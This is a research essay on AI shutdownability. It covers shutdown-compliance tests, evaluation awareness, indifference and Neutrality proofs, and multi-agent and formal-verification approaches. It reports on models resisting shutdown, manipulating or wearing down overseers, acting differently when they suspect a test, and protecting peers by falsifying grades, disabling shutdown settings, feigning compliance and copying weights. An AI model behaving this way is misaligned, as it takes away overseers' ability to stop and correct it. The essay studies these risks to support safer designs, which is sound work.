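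These results also depend on the models caring about the score in the prompt. The training gives some reason to think they did, since both almost always chose the higher-scoring of two lives of the same length. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses a simpler design, in which a model can take one, two or three points, but taking three brings a period of shutdown. A model that took two would apparently be giving up a point to avoid shutdown, but this wouldn't show whether it had violated Neutrality, because the prompt doesn't say what else the model could achieve with or without the shutdown.

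### The missing tests of vigilance and caution

In ShutdownMod, the researchers insert the shutdown request themselves. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would therefore score as fully compliant. They suggest that future tests should let agents influence whether and when a request arrives.

Such a test would be a step towards testing for vigilance, but vigilance also depends on the overseer. A tester would need people, or a realistic simulation of them, who saw what the agent showed them and could stop it. The tester would also need an independent judgment of which runs they should have stopped. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) measures part of this by comparing agents' estimates of their own success with the results. After finishing their tasks, agents built on Gemini put their chance of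 success at 77 percent, but they had succeeded in only 22 percent of cases. An overseer who relied on such estimates would leave many failing agents running. But nobody in this study had to decide whether to stop an agent, and an overseer who knew about the overconfidence could allow for it.

The overseer's attention can also lapse. Perez describes exercises in which models undermined the people meant to catch them, and attributes the models' success as much to evaluators growing inattentive and trusting as to the models' skill. These exercises are closer to what a vigilance test would have to measure, because they include people's reactions to the agent.

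The experiments closest to testing caution interrupt agents during a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web-browsing agents by adding to, revising or retracting their instructions partway through. Even capable agents often kept relying on outdated assumptions or failed to account for changes they had already made. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested whether interrupted agents could safely resume. In its tests with files, an agent could restore its saved work exactly and complete its task even though it had resumed from a point the rules didn't allow.

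Both studies show that interruptions can leave problems behind, but both are about continuing the work, whereas caution concerns what happens if the agent stops for good. A tester could run an agent in a simulated hospital, let it change the records system, stop it at random moments and check whether the staff could still find a patient's medication. ShutdownMod can't test this in its present form, because it blocks the commands that would have had effects. A full test would also need an agreed neutral level.

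### What a test with no failures establishes

Grok 4.6 had no non-compliant responses in 3,000 tests on SWE-bench. If its true rate of non-compliance is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 3,000, the bound is about 0.1 percent, which would still allow about ten failures a day in a system that received 10,000 shutdown requests a day.

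But the 3,000 tests used only 50 tasks, with 60 requests in each. If a model has a fault that appears in certain tasks regardless of the request's wording or timing, 60 requests in one task provide no more information than one. The effective sample size would then be 50, and the bound would be about 5.8 percent. If a model's responses within a task are only partly related, the bound lies between that figure and the bound for 3,000 independent tests. Biyani and colleagues estimate their uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. They warn that when there are no failures, this method can give an interval of exactly zero even if the risk is not zero.

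More tests would lower these bounds, but slowly. In an earlier example based on Nayebi's bound, an agent that could cause very large losses had to fail less than once in a million interactions. Showing this at 95 percent confidence would take about three million independent tests without a failure.

Both bounds also assume that the tests are a random sample of the situations of interest. A set of fifty software bugs can't represent tasks at a power station, and it might not represent other software work, since Qwen's rates on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench differ. Biyani and colleagues add that they tested models only with goals supplied in the prompt. A model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might resist shutdown more when pursuing it.

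Carey and Everitt's standard for obedience is shutdown with probability 1 under an imposed request. A single refusal of a genuine request shows that an agent fails this standard, but no number of successful tests can show that an agent meets it. Neutrality is also much easier to refute than to establish by testing, because it covers every pair of options that meets its conditions. Successful tests can bound the failure rate in familiar situations, but a developer who wants to claim more needs some other reason to expect the behavior to carry over to unfamiliar ones.

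### Whether agents recognize the tests

That expectation is weaker if an agent can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that leading models, when asked, can distinguish records of tests from records of deployment well above chance. Evidence is mixed on whether this awareness changes their behavior. In some experiments, increasing or reducing a model's awareness of being tested changed how safely it behaved, though in different directions for different models. In another, adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers.

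Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each ShutdownMod transcript came from an evaluation. The table gives the average estimates.

| Source | Before the shutdown exchange | With the shutdown exchange |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| SWE-chat | 0.430 | 0.788 |

The benchmark tasks looked like evaluations before anyone mentioned shutdown. The developers' sessions didn't, but the shutdown exchange nearly doubled their score for resembling an evaluation, to 0.788. That is still closer to real deployments than to real evaluations, which averaged 0.807 and 0.966 when the same judges scored a separate set of records. Shutdown requests that came late in a session were harder to recognize as tests than early ones, perhaps because the judges had seen more of the developer's work by then.

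These scores support using real sessions for shutdown tests. They don't show what the tested models recognized, because the judges were different models that saw both the requests and the tested models' replies. A model could also suspect a test without mentioning it.

Such suspicion could bias the results in either direction. An agent that behaved well only during tests would look too safe, but suspicion can also produce resistance. In the math-problem experiment, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a language model to classify Gemini's reasoning. In 33 percent of the trials where Gemini failed to comply immediately, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The same was true of 89 percent of the failures that remained after an instruction to allow shutdown. Some of these models may have resisted because they treated getting around the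 shutdown as the puzzle.

Making a test more realistic can't always keep a model from suspecting that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the relevant risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. A model that knew roughly how people use it could therefore suspect a test from the task alone.

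Records of real use avoid this difficulty but give researchers less control. In October 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported one such case from OpenAI in *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启*. An internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging its own restart but decided against it. It saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved its work to the new environment.

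Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the behavior wasn't misalignment, but that a model's preparations for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. Judged by its actions, the model kept its overseer informed and didn't disobey any requests. The report doesn't establish what the model would have done if the researcher had read the warning and not sent the key.

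## Whether a behavioral definition can be the target of a combined guarantee

A developer who can't establish obedience by testing might try to prove it from the agent's design. But each existing proof covers one kind of agent, and it is often unclear which kind training has produced. A combined guarantee would draw on several proofs, so the developer could be confident in the agent's behavior without knowing which kind of agent it was.

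### Joining proofs about different agents

Suppose one proof shows that every A-type agent has behavior B, and another shows that every C-type agent has B. Together they show that any agent of either type has B. Suppose also that a developer has credence 0.6 that a trained agent is A-type, 0.3 that it is C-type and 0.1 that it is neither. No agent can be both types, so the developer should be at least 90 percent confident that the agent has B, and perhaps more, since an agent of neither type might also have B.

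A combined guarantee works only if both proofs establish the same property B. If A-type agents are shutdown instructable and C-type agents are neutral, the developer can be 90 percent confident that the agent has one property or the other. That helps an overseer little, because a neutral agent may let a bad run continue rather than lose one paperclip by giving a warning.

A proof that every agent of *both* types has B is even less useful. Its conclusion is true, but no agent belongs to both types, so it adds nothing to the developer's confidence. Taking one helpful premise from each of two papers can easily produce such a proof. For example, utility indifference assumes complete preferences and Thornley's design assumes incomplete ones, so an argument that used both premises would apply to no agent.

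Installing both mechanisms can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a developer using A's method alone would be 80 percent confident of getting an A-type agent. With both methods, the developer might be 30 percent confident of getting an A-type agent, 20 percent of a C-type agent and 50 percent of neither, so confidence that either guarantee applies would fall from 80 to 50 percent. Utility indifference needs a compensating term that exactly cancels what the agent would gain by staying on, while Thornley's method rewards the agent for choosing at random between lives of different lengths. A model trained on both might choose at random in situations that resemble its training and follow a slightly wrong compensating term everywhere else. It might still behave well, but neither proof would apply to it.

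The credences must also cover every premise of each proof. Most proofs need a bridging assumption, which links a fact about the agent's design to the behavioral definition. If the developer gives A's bridging assumption a 50 percent chance of being true, the A-type case contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the total falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If both proofs need the *same* assumption, such as an attentive overseer, neither proof applies if it is false. If the developer is 70 percent confident in that assumption whichever type the agent is, the total is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

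### What the indifference proofs assume

Carey and Everitt link utility indifference to the weak form of shutdown instructability. In their version, the utility that rewards shutting down is simply a penalty of k for failing to shut down. Their theorem needs four conditions:

1. If the agent's early decisions are the best ones for its normal task, supposing that no request arrives, the overseer will be vigilant.
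2. After those decisions, the agent is still able to obey every request that actually comes.
3. Under every policy, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none.
4. Under every policy, shutdown would leave the overseer at or above the neutral level.

The proof starts from Soares and colleagues' result that a utility-indifferent agent makes its early decisions as if no request could arrive. Condition 1 then gives vigilance, and condition 4 gives caution. Condition 2 makes obedience possible, and a large enough penalty makes it worthwhile. Rarer disobedience requires a larger penalty. Suppose the agent's expected normal reward is always between -10 and 10, and the rarest possible pattern of disobedience has a probability of 0.01. A penalty above 2 × 10 / 0.01 = 2,000 is then enough.

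The design contributes only obedience, one of the three parts of shutdown instructability. The theorem almost directly assumes the other two, vigilance and caution. Condition 4 is especially strong because it must hold for every policy the agent could adopt, including one that takes over a hospital's records.

Causal indifference, a variant that Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, does better. The agent maximizes

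E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

R_N is the agent's normal reward, and R_S is −k if the agent fails to shut down and 0 otherwise. In effect, the agent plans for two worlds, one where someone has imposed an instruction to continue and one where they have imposed a shutdown request. It can't make either world more likely, so it gains nothing by influencing the request, but it has to be ready for both.

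Suppose an agent can build a helper that adds 2 to its normal reward but ignores shutdown requests. A utility-indifferent agent builds it, because it plans as if no request could arrive. A causally indifferent agent also gains 2 in the world without a request, but it loses a larger penalty, k, in the world where a request is imposed, so it doesn't build the helper. Causal indifference leads to full shutdown instructability because its calculation includes imposed requests. It also needs fewer conditions: there must be some obedient policy, and for every sufficiently large penalty, the agent's best policies must ensure vigilance and be cautious.

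The vigilance condition can still fail. In the example where a utility-indifferent agent manipulates its operator, leaving the operator with an expected utility of −¼, a causally indifferent agent chooses the same policy because manipulation raises its normal reward even if the request stays fixed. Both methods remove the agent's reason to influence the request, but the agent can have other reasons to manipulate the operator. For example, a chatbot might be charming because charm holds people's attention.

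### Assistance and what each side knows

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, gives an agent the task of serving a human whose values it has to learn. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is shutdown aligned, meaning that it shuts down whenever the overseer needs it to, under four conditions:

1. By the time it responds, it knows the overseer's values.
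2. Its own decision determines whether the system stops.
3. The overseer never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. It knows everything else that the overseer has observed.

To get from there to weak shutdown instructability, Carey and Everitt use their theorem that a cautious, shutdown aligned agent must let the overseer instruct it accurately if it is uncertain what the overseer wants. This theorem is hard to combine with the earlier result. The earlier result requires an agent that knows the overseer's values and observations, and such an agent can work out for itself whether shutdown is better. The theorem requires an agent that is uncertain about this. Its proof requires the agent to remain uncertain whatever it has observed, including an instruction to carry on, unless the overseer is always vigilant and never requests shutdown. Apart from such trivial cases, no agent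 satisfies both sets of premises. A looser condition could require uncertainty only when the overseer has asked for shutdown. The honest chatbot would satisfy that condition, but the theorem would need a new proof. Carey and Everitt say that the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

The agent's beliefs about the overseer must also be right. In another example, an operator wants one of three actions, all equally likely. One kind of operator always reports this wish accurately, while the other kind, if manipulated, names the next action on the list. An agent that expects the second kind does best by manipulating the operator and then decoding the report. If the operator is the first kind, the agent decodes a true report into the wrong action, and its expected utility is −⅔. An agent that follows the report without manipulating the operator gets ⅔ with either kind.

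Garber and colleagues examine what happens when the human and the assistant know different things. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, no policy does better than always waiting for approval. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less.

In a variant of the file-deletion example, the assistant sees which of two types of code it has, and the human sees which version of an operating system is running. The table gives the value of running the code for each of the six combinations, which are equally likely.

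| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait. The human then approves on version 2.0 and blocks everything else, for an average of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the human can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run type A code without asking and wait only with type B, which the human blocks only on version 1.0. The average is then (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always waited.

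In this game, acting without waiting means disabling the off switch, so the better plan isn't obedient. This matters for combined guarantees because an obvious way to promote vigilance is to tell the overseer more. Garber and colleagues also show that letting an assistant send one additional message can change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. If it can communicate everything it has observed, always waiting is again among the best policies. A developer who added a reporting channel to an assistance-based agent could therefore weaken the obedience the original design provided.

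### Making the definition a constraint

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm, constrained optimization, avoids bridging assumptions by using the definition directly. It searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that are obedient and cautious and ensure vigilance. Therefore, if any policy meets these constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable one. Suppose the reward is the share of users who stay in conversation. The charming chatbot that opens new windows keeps everyone, while the honest chatbot keeps half. The algorithm still rejects the charming one because it breaks the constraints on obedience and vigilance.

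To check a policy for vigilance or caution, the algorithm needs the overseer's utility function and an accurate model of the environment. A designer who had both would have much less need for shutdown requests, though Carey and Everitt add that shutdown instructability could still help if the overseer's values changed.

An error in the utility function affects the three constraints differently. If the designers wrongly believed that everyone benefits from being charmed, the vigilance constraint would allow a chatbot to charm its users so that they never ask to leave. The obedience constraint would still require it to stop if someone did ask, because that constraint doesn't depend on utility.

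### Linking Neutrality to shutdown instructability

Thornley proves that a neutral agent won't resist shutdown in any situation where resisting is costly to it. The theorem concerns the options as the agent understands them and ranks them, while Carey and Everitt's definition concerns what actually happens and what the overseer values. Thornley's paper doesn't connect the two. A proof that neutral agents are obedient would need at least these assumptions:

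1. **The agent knows which actions interfere with shutdown.** An agent might delete a file that it believes is unused and so break its own shutdown receiver. It would still be neutral but no longer obedient.
2. **Interfering is costly at every opportunity.** This includes opportunities before any request, such as building a robot in advance to resist on the agent's behalf.
3. **The shutdown mechanism works if the agent leaves it alone.** Not resisting is different from stopping, so a signal has to halt the agent and any subagents, or the agent has to obey it.
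4. **Ordinary work doesn't block the mechanism by accident.** A factory on top of the only shutdown button would defeat obedience without any intention to resist.
5. **The agent stays neutral.** A proof about neutral agents no longer covers an agent that has changed its preferences.

The agent doesn't need an accurate estimate of its chance of being shut down. A neutral agent's choices don't depend on how probable each trajectory length is, as long as the probability isn't zero. An agent that puts its chance of shutdown at 1 percent when it is really 90 percent will make the same choice as one with the correct estimate, provided that both expect to achieve the same things at each length.

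The fifth assumption is open to doubt. Economists and philosophers have described "money pumps", series of trades that lead an agent with incomplete preferences to pay for something it could have had for free. An agent that noticed this danger might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it can instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it.

Another case concerns Neutrality more directly. Suppose option X gives an 80 percent chance of a short life worth 1 and a 20 percent chance of a long life worth 6. Option Y gives a 20 percent chance of a short life worth 1 and an 80 percent chance of a long life worth 5. A neutral agent chooses X, which is equally good in a short life and better in a long one. Now suppose the agent must commit to an option before a coin toss. On heads it gets that option, and on tails it gets a long life worth 1. A long life is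 then worth about 1.8 on average if the agent chose X and about 2.8 if it chose Y, because choosing Y makes it more likely that a long life came from heads. A neutral agent therefore commits to Y, although it would choose X if it could choose after seeing heads.

If X is allowing shutdown and Y is resisting it, the agent has a reason to change its preferences before the toss. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult, resource-intensive and usually visible to people, who could then shut the agent down.

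Hudson proves that an agent with a transformed goal has no incentive to change that goal. The agent gets its reward as soon as it chooses an action, so changing its goal would come too late to affect that reward. For neutral agents, there is so far only an argument that goal changes would be rare.

Even if all five assumptions held, they would establish only obedience. Proving vigilance would also require assuming that the overseer can notice trouble without warnings that the agent would have to sacrifice something to give. Proving caution would require assuming that the agent's most productive plans don't make it indispensable. As with indifference, these assumptions are nearly the same as what the proof is meant to show.

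### Mechanisms that support each other

Two mechanisms can also combine if one supplies a premise that the other needs. Thornley describes full alignment and a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown as the first two lines of defense, with Neutrality as a third in case both fall short. Trying to give the agent this aversion can support Neutrality even if the attempt mostly fails. A weak and patchy aversion still makes resisting slightly worse for the agent wherever the aversion applies, and that is enough to keep a neutral agent from resisting.

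Take the agent that can switch off its shutdown receiver while it waits for a delivery of wire. Suppose it will make two paperclips in a short life and five in a long one, whatever it does. Its chance of a short life is 90 percent if it leaves the receiver alone and 10 percent if it switches the receiver off. Suppose also that training has given it an aversion to switching off the receiver that is worth only a thousandth of a paperclip.

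| | No aversion | Slight aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that maximizes expected paperclips | switches it off | switches it off |
| Neutral agent | may switch it off | leaves it alone |

Switching off the receiver raises the maximizer's expected paperclips from 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7, so only an aversion worth more than 2.4 paperclips would stop it. With an aversion worth just 0.001 paperclips, the neutral agent values switching off the receiver at 1.999 instead of 2 in a short life and 4.999 instead of 5 in a long one, and it won't accept that loss to make a long life more likely. Neutrality and the small aversion together keep the agent from switching off the receiver, though neither is enough alone.

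The two mechanisms are compatible because the aversion is a preference between lives of the same length, which Neutrality permits. Both must be present, so the developer's confidence in the combination can't exceed the lower of the two credences. The aversion also doesn't deter ways of resisting that the agent doesn't dislike. And if the agent takes surviving as evidence of its own power, so that it expects ten paperclips after resisting and three after allowing shutdown, the aversion has to be worth at least seven paperclips before Neutrality rules out resisting.

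*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) proposes another way to divide the work. A small module, with code simple enough for engineers to verify, overrides the agent's actions when it detects a shutdown command. The rest of the system must have a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, even if programmers have made large errors elsewhere.

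A neutral agent suits part of this plan. It won't remove the module if that means giving something up, and the module makes the agent stop, which Neutrality doesn't require. But a neutral agent won't give anything up to repair the module merely because a working one changes its chance of shutdown. Developers would have to add a slight preference for a working module in both short and long lives.

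### Systems of several agents

Two agents that each obey shutdown requests when tested alone can form a system that does not. Suppose each agent stops when asked, but also restarts any other agent that has stopped, as part of its maintenance duties. If an overseer stops one, the other will soon restart it. Both stay off only if the overseer stops them at the same time.

Caution has a similar problem. If two agents each control a hospital's power supply, shutting down either one does no harm while the other is running, but shutting down both cuts the hospital's power. Vigilance depends on the overseer's attention, which is divided among the agents. An overseer who can follow one agent's log may miss a warning when there are fifty logs to follow. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies the related question of when to use limited human oversight.

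Neutrality constrains what an agent will give up to influence its *own* lifespan. Suppose the overseer wants to shut down a second agent that supplies a neutral agent with wire. Without the supplier, the neutral agent makes two paperclips in a short life and five in a long one. If it gives up one paperclip to protect the supplier, the extra wire lets it make three more in either case, for totals of four and seven. Neutrality therefore requires it to protect the supplier.

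Hudson's proof covers the subagents an agent creates, the subagents those create, and so on. The transformation lets the original agent refuse changes to the goals of the agents it creates, and then scores its actions as if it had refused, so it doesn't lose anything by creating agents that accept correction. The penalty for creating agents that won't accept correction must be larger than the greatest possible difference in value between two actions. If the best and worst actions differ by 10, a penalty of 11 is enough. Hudson suggests that in the short term, designers could apply the penalty to actions that train a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. This approach doesn't cover agents that already existed and that the original agent works with.

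Existing models sometimes protect other AI agents. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports tests of eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told the models about past interactions with another AI agent but never told them to protect it. All eight sometimes did, by introducing errors into their reports, changing settings to disable a shutdown process, pretending to comply, or copying the other model's weights elsewhere. The rates varied and reached 99 percent in some conditions. Models also protected themselves more when a peer was present, so testing an agent alone may underestimate how much it will resist shutdown when other agents are present.

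*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of these models, describes the tasks in more detail. In one, a model grades a peer on a year of financial results. The results show steady losses, so an honest grade is a C, which triggers the peer's shutdown. In another, a model is told to move only recent files off a server that is about to close. The peer's weights are older, so the model should leave them behind.

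The replication confirmed that models protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Four models treated a human colleague who might be fired much as they treated an AI that might be shut down, which suggests that the cause isn't loyalty to other AIs in particular.

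For a behavioral definition, why a model protects a peer from shutdown matters less than the stage at which it does so. A model that inflates a peer's grade keeps the overseer from requesting a shutdown they would want, so vigilance fails. A model that edits the peer's shutdown settings makes the request ineffective, so obedience fails. In both cases the peer itself may have done nothing, so a guarantee about a system has to cover every agent that can affect whether the overseer requests a shutdown or whether the request works.

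### Two tools from formal methods

Engineers have long verified hardware and software systems made of many parts, and two of their tools suit this problem. Carey and Everitt, Thornley, Hudson, and Garber and colleagues use neither, and it is uncertain whether anyone else has applied them to shutdown.

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component guarantees, provided that its surroundings meet certain assumptions. To verify the system, an engineer checks that each component keeps its contract and that the components' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions. A set of contracts for shutdown might look like this:

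| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown module | It is intact and the signal reaches it | The agent and all registered subagents stop |
| Agent | Interfering with the module is always costly | It leaves the module intact and registers its subagents |
| Logging program | The agent can't alter its records | The overseer receives accurate logs |
| Overseer | The logs are accurate and short enough to read | They request shutdown when it would be better |

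The first two contracts support obedience and the last two support vigilance. Nothing in the table ensures caution, guarantees that the signal reaches the module, or requires any component to keep the logs short. The agent's contract specifies only its behavior, so a developer could satisfy it with a neutral agent, an indifferent agent or some other kind, and could replace one with another without redoing the rest of the proof.

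Contracts that depend on each other in a circle may not guarantee the behavior they describe. Suppose two monitoring agents each guarantee to report honestly as long as the other does. If both lie, neither breaks its contract.

A hyperproperty is a requirement that an engineer can check only by comparing several possible runs of a system. "The system never keeps running after a request" isn't one, because a single run can violate it. Invariance is a hyperproperty, since it compares a run in which shutdown requests take effect with one in which they don't. It closely resembles noninterference, a standard security requirement that secret information must not affect what outsiders can see. Here, the secret is whether requests take effect, and outsiders see the agent's actions. Vigilance and caution are also hyperproperties, because they depend on averages over many runs. So is Neutrality, because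 it compares an agent's choices in different situations.

If a specification judges each run separately, a program that produces only some of the permitted runs still satisfies it. A hyperproperty of the full set of permitted runs, however, may not hold for such a program. Suppose a specification lets an agent do two jobs in either order, whether or not its switch works. A programmer could satisfy it with an agent that does the first job first when the switch works and the second job first when it doesn't. Each run would be permitted, but the order would now depend on the switch, so the agent would no longer be invariant. A developer who proves a hyperproperty of a design therefore has to check it again in the finished system.

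### Choosing a target

The table compares four possible targets for a combined guarantee. The listed proofs all depend on the conditions discussed above.

| Target | Mentions the overseer's values? | Designs with a route to it | What the overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown instructability | yes | causal indifference, constrained optimization | benefit on average, and protection if their values change and they stay vigilant |
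| Weak shutdown instructability | yes | the same two, utility indifference and, in narrow cases, assistance | benefit on average under their present values |
| Obedience plus Neutrality | no | Thornley's design, if a bridging proof can be found | a system that stops on request and makes no sacrifices to influence the request |
| Obedience alone | no | causal indifference, constrained optimization, Hudson's transformed goals | a system that stops on request |

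Full shutdown instructability offers the strongest guarantee, but each method of achieving it either assumes vigilance or requires the overseer's utility function. Utility indifference and, in narrow cases, assistance can also achieve the weak form, which is still enough for the proof of benefit. But the weak form covers only requests that actually occur, so it may fail when the overseer's habits change.

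Guaranteeing obedience alone requires fewer assumptions. Carey and Everitt's proof for causal indifference uses its condition on vigilance and caution only to establish those two properties, and the obedience part assumes only that some obedient policy exists. A developer who aimed only at obedience could therefore drop the assumption about the overseer, which might also remove the doubt that halved the A-type case in the earlier calculation. For utility indifference, aiming only at obedience leaves conditions 2 and 3, which yield obedience on distribution. Hudson's transformed goals lead to obedience as long as accepting a request actually stops the system. Obedience is also the property that current tests come closest to measuring.

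Adding Neutrality would rule out some of the behavior that obedience permits, such as making a sacrifice to falsify a log. But it would also exclude some designs, including causally indifferent agents, even though they seem close to neutral because they plan as if they couldn't influence the request. Neutrality requires an agent to prefer two paperclips to one in a life that a request cuts short. A causally indifferent agent has no reason to prefer two, because its reward after a request depends only on whether it stops.

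A weaker condition might cover both designs by requiring only that the agent take an option when it is better for the agent at *every* length. In a setting with one possible request, a causally indifferent agent would satisfy this condition as long as both options were equally obedient and surviving gave it no new information. The condition would still forbid the agent from making itself worse off at every length merely to change its chance of shutdown. It would also forbid the agent from giving up a paperclip in every case to warn its overseer, so it has the same conflict with vigilance.

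For now, obedience is the most practical shared target, because proofs about quite different agents can establish it without sharing assumptions about what people value. Vigilance and caution have to be secured by other means. Some of these needn't involve the agent's motives, such as an independent logging program or a manual system that the hospital keeps in working order.
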